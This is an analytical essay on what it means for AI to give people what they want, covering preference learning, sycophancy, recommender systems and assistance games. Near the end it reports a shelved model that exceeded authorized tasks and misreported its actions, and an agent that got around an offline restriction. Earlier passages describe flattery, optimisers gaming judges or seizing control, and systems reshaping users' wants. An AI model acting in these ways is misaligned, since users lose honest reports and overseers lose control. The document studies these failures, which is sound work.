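Many technical methods treat inconsistent labels as noise around a true preference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) jointly estimates the true preference for each pair of answers and the reliability of each annotator. Annotators whose labels often match the estimated preferences get higher reliability scores, and their labels count for more in the next round of estimates. This repeats until the estimates settle, and the method then trains on whichever answer in each pair is more likely to be the preferred one. It works well if there is a true answer and some annotators are careless, but it would still select a preferred answer if every annotator chose at random.

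*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often intransitive but uses the Bradley-Terry formula as an approximation. When labels form a cycle, its developers check them against a trusted reward model and either correct those that conflict with it or give them less weight. For the fifteen annotators with three answers, every label is accurate, so any correction would misreport somebody's preference.

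Defenders of this approach could answer that better noise models, with separate settings for each annotator and question, would handle any pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, and that if someone picks A in 75 per cent of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But they object that the types of answer need different treatment. They would leave out a non-attitude, while a constructed preference may still be informative if one knows how the question was worded. They also found inconsistency among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain it.

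### Models without a single score

Other researchers take cycles to be real preferences and change the formula to fit them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. In the simplest version, each answer is an arrow from the centre of a circle, and the score of A against B is

s(A, B) = x_A y_B − y_A x_B

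where x and y are the coordinates of each arrow's tip. The probability that A wins is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, as it should. If three arrows of length 0.68 point in directions a third of a turn apart, each beats the next by about 0.4, which reproduces the 60 per cent cycle that single scores could not fit.

This model predicted every comparison correctly on data with cycles, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50 and 63 per cent right. But Zhang and colleagues created the cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness, so the result shows that the model can represent cycles but not that annotators' preferences contain them. The model also beat Bradley-Terry on a standard test of reward models, by 7.4 percentage points when built on a small language model but only 1.3 when built on a larger one.

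Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that the arrows can make it hard to represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Their model adds an ordinary score to the arrows, so a fourth answer, D, can have a higher score than A, B and C. The model outperformed both earlier models, though by only about one percentage point on one test.

A model that fits a cycle still has to give the user an answer. Huang and colleagues train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative would beat more than half the time. In the 60 per cent cycle, this means giving A, B and C each a third of the time. That is a fair compromise between the fifteen annotators, but each would get their favourite answer only a third of the time, because the system cannot distinguish between users.

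*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) traces part of the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affected the annotators' judgements but is missing from the data. Its method estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range is wide if half the annotators love an answer and half hate it, and narrow if everyone finds it acceptable. Developers can then detect the disagreement and choose the safer answer. In Dana's case, the hidden context is the time of day. The method might show that her answers vary too much for one score to express, but it would need the time of each request to connect the variation to her evenings.

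These methods assume that the preferences exist and that the usual formula fails to capture them. If an annotator has no preference, a more flexible model may just fit her arbitrary answers more closely.

### Asking better questions

Developers can separate a weak preference from a missing one only by changing how they collect the data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's questions, at least 20 questions apart. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. For a more thorough check, developers could ask some questions in two wordings and have annotators rate accuracy and clarity separately, so that annotators do not have to decide each time which matters more. Wu proposes asking annotators how confident they are and having them state their criteria before they choose.

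*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where annotators had rated one answer much better. This gives cleaner test data, whether the other labels recorded real preferences inaccurately or recorded no preference at all. But it also removes the pairs that annotators found close, which may include the questions of value where developers most need people's views.

Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" button, which lets annotators say when they have no preference. Some will press it to save effort, and others will choose an answer to seem helpful even when they have no view. Developers would therefore still need to repeat some questions. They would also need to decide what the chatbot should do when most people are unsure.

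## Tests of language models: whether they can use the ordinary concept

A language model learns from countless uses of the word "want" before annotators label any answers to teach it what people want. Its training text includes novels, advice columns, complaints and apologies, in which people say what others want and correct each other's mistakes about this. If the model has learned the ordinary concept from these examples, as Dana's friend learned to choose her presents, developers may be able to use the concept without formally defining it.

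A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argued for a version of this hypothesis, in which a model trained on text already represents human values well, so developers only have to give those values priority, not specify them from scratch. The contributor accepted that human values are extremely hard to express as a mathematical utility function, but thought this was never their natural form. The hypothesis's claim about knowledge, that the model can apply the concept roughly as people do, is much easier to test than its claim about control, that developers can make the model's behaviour depend on the concept.

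### The burning building

The hypothesis would have seemed optimistic in 2007, when Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, asked readers to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their mother trapped inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. If it resets time 99 per cent of the time when a coin lands heads and 1 per cent of the time when it lands tails, the odds of ending up with tails rise from even to 99 to 1.

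The device doesn't understand English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further her body is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her into the sky. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new rule excludes one disaster and leaves others. The user wants her not only alive but unburned, not traumatised and still in touch with the people she knows. The user would also accept the death of the family dog, but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He thought a complete description of a person's judgements would be finite but long.

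In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was a partial answer to this worry. He distinguished understanding what people value from specifying it and from caring about it. He used "specifying" to mean having a function that people can consult about the value of any outcome. He thought GPT-4 was close to providing one, because it usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what he meant rather than what he literally said. Someone could describe the exploding building to such a model and ask whether this was the rescue the user wanted, without having listed explosions in advance.

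In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that it was about how much information it takes to describe human values, and therefore how much has to get into an AI's goals. He said that it had never been about what an AI could predict or understand, and that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. In later comments he said that the essay illustrates why sharply defined physical properties, such as distance from the building, can't express what a person wants.

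The success of language models is compatible with that narrower point, because a model that recognises a bad rescue relies on a vast number of learned parameters, not a short formula. Barnett accepted that values are complex, but thought this mainly showed that machines must learn them instead of having programmers write them down. A trained model is still a program, so it can count as a computable specification even if nobody can read the rule it follows.

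Barnett and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether a judge as good as an average person would be good enough. Barnett thought it would be, because the essay had located the relevant judgements in the user's brain. One objection is that a powerful optimiser would look for the cases that the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one bad plan in ten thousand. Someone who considers five plans probably won't see this happen, but a machine that searches a million bad plans will find about a hundred that pass. Yudkowsky also warned that if the judge were a person pressing a button, the machine might drug the person or seize the button. Barnett replied that evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that people could use other tools to monitor the machine. The objection is serious for a machine with that much freedom to search, but much less so for an assistant choosing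 between three shops.

### Knowing and caring

A model could answer every question about Dana correctly and have no tendency to help her, just as a con artist may know exactly what his victim wants. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considered whether GPT-4 merely predicted human morality without caring about it. He found this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour in training had generalised, but accepted that this did not immediately show that smarter systems would be easy to align.

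Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, also thought that a system can know what "helpfulness" means without being moved by it. But he argued that learning such concepts early makes them more likely to shape a system's motives. Evolution could not make people care about genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it until recently. He added that anyone who treats a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence should also count its good behaviour. This is reasonable, though he thought the motives behind the good behaviour might still be quite alien.

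Tests in which a model only has to identify what someone wants can't settle this dispute. Tests in which it has to carry out a task are somewhat more informative, because they show whether it uses that information.

### Requests that leave something out

People rarely say everything they want, so researchers have tested models on tasks with information removed. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete workplace tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. Each model ran 100 sessions.

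| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point at which it first asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through its actions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | Never asked |

Developers have since released newer models, so these figures may not describe the best current systems. It's also unclear whether 52 per cent is too high or too low without knowing how often a competent colleague would ask when given the same tasks. A good human assistant doesn't ask about every missing detail, and Christiano's definition of alignment allows a system to consider how annoying a question would be. The timing of the questions is easier to criticise, since an assistant that first asks halfway through may already have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

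A model that asks no questions may still have noticed that information is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies AI agents that write research reports, sorts their responses to incomplete questions into three types: asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing. Suppose Dana requests a report on the best way to quit smoking. One agent might ask whether she would take medication, another might say it is assuming she prefers not to, and a third might write the report as if she had told it everything. The second agent has used the ordinary concept of what a person wants about as well as the first, but it would score zero on a test that counted only questions.

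*AM-Bench* (2026) compares models' performance on 48 adapted tasks when they have complete information and when different kinds of information are missing. The difference is an estimate of how much asking a question could have helped. The benchmark also varies the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The same change of harness could improve one model's success and reduce another's, so a poor result may have little to do with how well the model understands what people want.

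These tests start from a complete task and remove part of it, while *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) starts from a person's hidden goals. In it, researchers told Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models to ask questions that would reveal the goals. DeepSeek, which had the list of goals, answered as the person might, and each questioning model then tried to identify the goals. The Mistral model asked six questions on average, Qwen four and Gemma two. Many of the questions were about things other than the goals, and fewer than a fifth of Qwen's were purely about clarifying goals.

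DeepSeek was easier to question than most people would be, because its answers often listed every goal explicitly. People can seldom do that. They might give a vague answer, or form a preference because somebody asked.

The test also depends on there being a correct list for the model to discover. It can show that a model finds definite wants, but not that the model would notice if there were none. A model that always produced a confident list could score well and then produce one for Nora even when she cannot rank teaching and translating. To test for this, researchers would have to include people with unsettled preferences and give the model credit for recognising that they are unsettled.

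### Predicting one person's answers

Dana's friend knows what Dana would like, not just what people usually like. Researchers test for this kind of knowledge with digital twins, which are language models given a record of one person's answers and asked to respond as that person would.

A widely used dataset for this purpose, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans. They completed 17 tasks, mostly classic tests of bias in judgement, and later repeated them, so researchers can compare a twin's accuracy with how well people reproduce their own answers (*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, 2026). In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from more than 500 answers per person averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy, or about 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark. This implies that people's earlier answers predicted their later ones with about 82 per cent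 accuracy. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins from interviews and surveys that predicted people's answers to a long-running American social survey 86 per cent as accurately as people reproduced their own.

These results are impressive, but a model could score above 100 per cent of the human benchmark, so 88 per cent leaves more room for improvement than it seems to. Someone who picks her favourite of two options 80 per cent of the time will match her own earlier choice only 68 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts her favourite will be right 80 per cent of the time.

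A twin can also score well without knowing anything about the individual. Suppose five people answer a question on a seven-point scale, and two twins try to predict their answers:

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's own answer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | |
| Twin that always gives the average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Twin that is always one point too high | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1.0 |

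The twin that always gives the average has the smaller error, although it gives the same answer for Ann and Eve. The twin that is always one point too high captures the difference between them exactly, and subtracting one from its answers would make them all correct. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* checks whether a twin captures such differences by measuring how its error changes as people's own answers rise. The first twin's error falls by one point for every point on the scale, from +2 for Ann to −2 for Eve, while the second twin's error stays at +1.

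This problem occurs in practice. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict people's personality scores from text they had written, with particular attention to people with unusually high or low scores. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the models' own default answers. GPT-4 gave the most convincing evidence of tracking individuals, but good results were limited to certain combinations of model and trait. If a questionnaire is familiar, a model may also have learned the typical answers from its training text. For one of its tests, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore used a new questionnaire that had not been available when developers trained the models.

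The Twin-2K-500 twins also reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. If the wording of a question changes a person's choice but not her twin's, the twin's answers will be steadier than hers, and an assistant that consulted the twin instead of her might act on a want she doesn't have. A twin without this fault would still reproduce Dana's relapses, as any accurate model of her would.

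### Instructions in ordinary language

Developers can also use the concept of wanting in the instructions they give a model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec set out in ordinary language how the companies' models should behave. Some people who discuss alignment think the most sensible goal is for a system to follow the common-sense meaning of such instructions. The system would then be aligned with a message, not directly with a person. The model must supply what the message leaves out, for example that someone who asks it to light a candle doesn't want it to burn the house down.

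To see how far this could help Dana, suppose her assistant's developer tells it: "Help users get what they want. Read their requests as they would normally mean them, and keep their longer-term aims in mind."

The assistant has an ordinary understanding of language, which the reward functions lacked. Anyone who understands Dana's morning request knows that it would be pointless if any later order cancelled it. But people also normally let an adult withdraw a restriction she has placed on herself. If Dana says at 11 pm that she has thought it over and no longer wants the restriction, the same understanding may favour placing the order. If she just asks for a pack, there is a stronger case for following the morning request.

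Her longer-term aims count against the order, but she does want the cigarettes, and the developer's instruction doesn't specify how to weigh the two. The developer could add that a calm request overrides one made during a craving, but that would be a normative assumption written in English instead of code.

The assistant's decision would also be hard to grade. Suppose 100 people who know Dana consider the case, and 60 would refuse the order while 40 would place it. A model that refuses would match 60 per cent of their answers, which is the highest score possible, but this would look poor beside a score of 99 per cent on cases like Nora's tea. Researchers therefore need to know how much people agree before they interpret a model's score. Where people are divided, a model that gives the majority's answer has shown that it can predict popular opinion, which may not be what Dana wants.

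### New powers and new models of the mind

People learned to use the word "want" in a world where nobody could directly edit another person's wants. A powerful AI might be able to. In a discussion among alignment researchers, one participant said he would be happy for an AI to stop his nose from itching instead of scratching it, but not for it to deal with his desire to have children by removing it. Dana would probably welcome a treatment that ended her craving and object to one that ended her wish to quit, though either would resolve her conflict.

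A language model could probably make the same distinction, because the ordinary concept extends to these cases fairly easily. The concept applies less clearly when an assistant spends a year gently persuading Dana to worry less about smoking, until she no longer wants to quit. If people have no settled way of describing such a case, a model can't learn one from their examples.

The concept may also disappear from the AI's own model of the world. Suppose an AI starts with a simple model of Dana that has a component for her wants, and the AI's goal is to satisfy whatever that component contains. As it learns more psychology, it replaces the simple model with a detailed one that includes her urges, the desires she endorses on reflection, what she believes her values are and what she will probably believe about them later, but no single component for wants. The AI's goal then refers to something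 missing from its model, and the AI needs a way to connect the old concept to the new components.

Nora's tea is little help in choosing how to reconnect the concept. Her urge, her beliefs and her considered judgement all favour the tea, so every way of reconnecting it would pass that test. The choice matters for Dana, because connecting the concept to her urges favours delivering the pack, while connecting it to her reflective desires favours refusing. An AI that had agreed with people on thousands of ordinary cases could therefore either deliver the pack or refuse.

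One suggestion is that the AI should return to an earlier state with a less detailed model of the person, since most people already have preferences about how an AI models them. This might prevent a sudden change in behaviour. But the AI would have to identify those preferences too, and a person may want it to use a simple model for some purposes and a detailed one for others.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested a finer distinction that a detailed model could use. Someone who stays in bed after the alarm wants to stay there, but would probably say that doing so doesn't fit their values. In Byrnes's account, people tend to call something a value when they are attracted both to it and to the idea of themselves doing it. Dana may be attracted to her cigarette but not to the idea of herself smoking it. Another participant replied that such a case is a conflict between values,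 and that people often describe themselves in flattering or mistaken ways. The distinction still gives an AI two more specific things to look for, although the idea of herself smoking may bother Dana much less at 11 pm than at breakfast.

Byrnes has also described how developers might make a future AI care about a concept it knows, if the AI learns in roughly the way a brain does. Such an AI would have one part that models the world and another that makes thoughts attractive or unattractive. The AI would learn the concept of human flourishing from language, so developers would not have to define it. They would then find the internal activity that represents the concept and edit the AI to make the concept extremely attractive. Byrnes compares this to a person whose greatest hero says that the moon is wonderful. The person comes to love the moon, and then also likes moon posters and hates the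 idea of a villain blowing up the moon.

Byrnes presents this as the least bad plan he knows and says he can't predict what the AI would do. As it learned more, the associations that make up its concept might no longer go together, and it would decide for itself which of them to care about. Developers could also pick out the wrong activity, such as activity that represents someone saying the words "human flourishing" in a video. Byrnes proposes that they study when the activity occurs and what it connects to before editing anything.

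A critic worried that an AI can only care about distinctions it can perceive. If it can't tell a happy smile from a forced one, it will in practice protect both. Byrnes answered that people can care about the real moon even when they can't see it. His answer shows that a concept can cover things beyond the present evidence, but the AI would still need to have learned the right concept. An assistant that had learned a concept of what Dana says she wants, rather than what she wants, would be motivated to carry out her latest order. Developers could look for this fault by checking whether the concept's activity depends only on her words. To check that they had found the right concept, they would have to decide whether it should be active when she asks for the pack.

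## Systems in use: which of a person's wants they served

Many people already use systems that have to act on some interpretation of what they want. A video site chooses what to play next, and a chatbot chooses how to answer. Their developers need signals they can collect in large quantities, so they mostly rely on what users click, watch and rate. Each of these signals may reflect one of a person's wants and miss another.

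### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, though she hopes he will take it away. A platform that shows people more of whatever they consume can make the same mistake, even if its owners care only about pleasing their users.

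In their model, each user has a deliberate self and an impulsive self. The deliberate self gains an average of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it wants another. Every item also costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self only reacts. With probability p, it moves straight on to the next item before the deliberate self can stop it. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The averages for one visit are

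items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

deliberate self's gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each line comes from the end of the visit, when only impulse keeps the user watching. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if it expects to lose by it. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Deliberate self's gain |
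|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Just under 0.83 | Almost 15 | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, viewing rises by nearly half and then stops altogether. The platform could also have reached an average visit of 14 items with content that held the deliberate self's interest for longer (p at 0 and q at about 0.93), and the user's gain would then have been 7 instead of 1.

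Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping content may also be better. If v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p, the gain increases from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero when p is about 0.9, where viewing peaks.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This is a normative assumption, but if we accept it, their model shows that developers who sincerely want to help, and not only those pursuing profit, could cause people to regret the time they spend on a platform by treating viewing time as a measure of what people want.

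### Feeds ranked by engagement

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users. One was the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what the user would engage with, and the other was the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

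Participants rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall than those in the other list (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political posts lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's political posts also expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their posts. Engagement and stated preference therefore don't conflict much for most content. They diverge over politics, though even there the difference in ratings is small.

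Ranking a feed by stated preferences can also make it more one-sided. Milli and colleagues reranked each person's roughly twenty posts by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly changed. People may want one-sided feeds on reflection as well as on impulse, but they had few civil posts from opponents to choose from, since the pool was only about twenty posts and half of those had been selected for engagement.

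In a newer audit of the same platform, now called X, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026) asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about broader values such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between a person's values and those in posts from accounts the person followed was 0.30, while the correlation with the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts was −0.15. The second correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found it slightly positive for Republicans.

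Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the mismatch. People tended to like and repost things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats had a slight tendency to reply to posts that went against theirs. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times more weight than a predicted like. The explanation is tentative because replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement and the study did not test whether they caused the mismatch.

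If it is right, the two-selves model doesn't quite fit. Someone who writes a careful reply to a post she finds offensive may be acting on a considered want to rebut it, and still not want ten more posts like it. An algorithm that showed her more would be wrongly treating a deliberate reply as a sign that she wants similar posts, rather than exploiting an impulse.

The audits show that X's ranking favoured engagement over what people said they wanted or valued when the two conflicted, but they can't show why the company built it that way, because several explanations could produce the same feed. Its developers may have misunderstood the concept of wanting and believed that people want whatever they engage with. They may have understood the difference but had no good way to measure what people want, since users answer surveys far less often than they click. Or they may have had no reason to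 look for a better measure, because a platform earns advertising revenue by keeping people on the site.

### The GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up seems to be better evidence of what someone wants than viewing time, because people give it deliberately, but it can still mislead. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. OpenAI explained in *expanding on sycophancy* that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

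OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that this weakened the influence of other rewards. It adds that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but good results from a trial with a small number of users persuaded the company to release it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the withdrawal, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

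The ratings probably reflected what users liked. Suppose Nora asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to open a tea shop. She may want encouragement and also want to avoid losing her savings. If the chatbot tells her that the plan is brilliant, she can honestly give it a thumbs-up before she can find out whether the advice was good. Her rating then accurately shows that she got the encouragement she wanted, but not whether the advice will help her keep her savings.

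OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the changes "may have played a part" in combination, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause. OpenAI described the problem as a failure of measurement. Incentives could also have contributed, since the company benefits when people use its product more, and its trials also tracked usage. OpenAI's own account can't rule this out.

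OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to resent, but it would not discourage flattery that changes people so they never resent it.

### Systems that change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order her some. So far her case is like Dana's. But if developers train the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied with a life she had asked for help to avoid.

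Carroll and colleagues represent a person by a set of reward functions. The person has one of them at any time, and the system's actions can affect which one. Developers must then choose which of these functions to judge the system by. In one of their examples, Bob's feed could turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because Bob judges it before it changes him. Each later one scores 100 because he judges it as the conspiracy theorist he has become. After three videos the total is 100, so a system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment does best by converting him.

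They compare eight objectives, including these five:

| Whose judgement counts | Why it seems reasonable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | She is the one living through it | The system gains by converting Bob |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system seems to have no reason to influence her | She may be stuck with wants she would have outgrown |
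| The person as she would have been without the system | People change anyway | The system can't help her to improve on that |
| Every version of her that is possible | No version of her would prefer that the system had done nothing | Often the system may do nothing at all |

Serving a person's initial wants can even lead a system to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

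A system optimised only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one optimised over a longer period can account for the trust that clickbait destroys. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with one irreversible change, a system scored on total moment-to-moment satisfaction over a long enough period will always do best by changing the person, as long as the changed person can be more satisfied on average. OpenAI's plan to favour long-term satisfaction could therefore reduce one kind of flattery while strengthening the incentive for more lasting influence.

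People often welcome influence, and they go to tutors and therapists partly to be changed. Suppose Bob's feed showed him opera instead of conspiracy theories, and he hated it at first and then loved it. The numbers could be the same, but few people would object to the feed's influence. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that the mathematical structure of a case may not identify the right objective, so developers again need a normative assumption, this time about which changes are legitimate.

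These cases are invented, so they show what a system could gain by changing people and not how often this happens. *Constructive Alignment* cites several studies of real systems:

- In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changes to what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed.
- People whom researchers assigned to leave Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed less news, became less polarized and reported greater well-being.
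- Recommender systems made what people consumed more alike without making them more satisfied overall.
- Generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse.

This is good evidence that such systems affect people, but weaker evidence that they change what people want. Moods, opinions and habits are not quite wants, and an experiment on nearly 700,000 people can detect a very small shift. The studies also don't show that any system influenced people because doing so made them easier to satisfy. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the Facebook and Instagram ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political polarization over periods of up to three months. That is compatible with the results from people who left Facebook, because using a platform may affect someone even if its ranking of posts makes little difference.

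### When the want was plain

Some systems fail people whose wants are clear. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of the results of internal tests. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model tended to exceed its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

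Suppose Nora asks an assistant to find the price of a new kettle but not to buy one. It buys one and tells her that it only compared prices. We can see that it failed her without a theory of desire, because she has no conflicting wants about the purchase, she stated the limit, and her answer wouldn't change over time.

The limits are less clear when people don't state them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model staying within its authority and persisting when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at persisting. Users want both, and they may disagree about how often an assistant should stop to ask. But this does not excuse inaccurate reports, since hardly anybody wants a false account of what an assistant has done. The press accounts give no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how often the model exceeded its authority or misreported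 its work.

Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, an agent in training, got around an explicit restriction to offline work and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

A better definition of wanting would have done little to prevent these failures. OpenAI's testers understood what users wanted well enough to see that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. One possible cause, suggested by Jain's trade-off, is that training a model to push past obstacles may also make it push past limits people have set. If so, the developers had an adequate concept of what people wanted but did not get the model to act on it reliably.

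## Consequences for the design of AI systems

A developer who can make a model act reliably on an account of what people want still has to choose which account to use. Most proposals take one of six approaches. All six depend on people using the word "want" consistently enough to understand one another, and Dana's case and the philosophers' puzzles give little reason to doubt that they do. The approaches differ in their other requirements.

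| Approach | Must the person's wants fit together? | Must there be a fact about what she wants? | What must developers specify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise one inferred reward function | Yes | Yes | A way to infer the function |
| Stay uncertain about the reward and ask | Yes, because one hidden reward function has to describe them | Yes | How her behaviour and answers relate to what she wants |
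| Act only where plausible readings agree | No | Only where the system acts | Which readings are plausible |
| Follow the instruction as meant, within a narrow task | Only within the task | Only within the task | Where the task ends |
| Follow the norms of a role | No | No | The norms |
| Help people form their preferences | No | No | Which kinds of influence are acceptable |

### Acting on a best guess

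The simplest approach is to infer one reward function from a person's behaviour or ratings and then do whatever scores highest on it. Suppose Dana's assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she wants what she is asking for tonight and a 0.4 probability that she wants what she asked for this morning. Suppose also that the outcomes would be worth this much to her:

| | Tonight's request is what she wants (0.6) | The morning's request is what she wants (0.4) | Average |
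|---|---|---|---|
| Order the pack | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Refuse | −4 | +10 | 1.6 |

An assistant that kept only the likelier reward function would compare 10 with −4 and place the order. If it averaged over both instead, it would refuse, because ordering does so much harm if the guess is wrong. With these payoffs, it should order only if the probability that she wants the pack is above about 0.68.

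Committing to one reward function therefore discards the assistant's uncertainty, which matters most when a mistake would do serious harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still defend single reward functions for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People can usually say how much quality they would give up for a lower price, so one score represents their preferences well enough. If the system also stops when the job is done, a poor score affects little beyond that one order. This defence works well for an assistant that buys Nora's tea and biscuits. But a grocery order can also include cigarettes, and Dana has no settled view of how much a calm evening is worth relative to her plan to quit.

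Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that a model can match the preferences in its training data and still lack consistent values. Li cites 2024 research in which language models showed a coherent set of values only when researchers gave them a personality to adopt. Those models are now old, but the criticism applies to any developer who tests a reward function only on the kind of choices used to train it.

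### Staying uncertain and asking

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. Because the assistant does well only if the outcome is good by that function, it has a reason to watch what the person does, ask questions and accept corrections.

Suppose an assistant thinks a kettle is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to Nora. Buying it straight away is worth 1 on average. Proposing the purchase and letting her veto it is worth 3 on average, because she would approve the good purchase and block the bad one. RLHF gives an assistant less incentive to check with her first. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF rewards a model for single answers that annotators rate highly, which discourages clarifying questions and can encourage deception.

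Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in toy settings. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a version of the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Their program predicts the finished house and the player's next moves, then searches ahead for useful actions. In a study with human players, participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the program would break others like them.

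Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the same idea to language models. Their method has a model list several hypotheses about what the user intends and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then imagines how the user would answer a question under each hypothesis, and estimates how much better it could act afterwards. It asks only if

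value of acting after the answer − cost of asking > value of acting now

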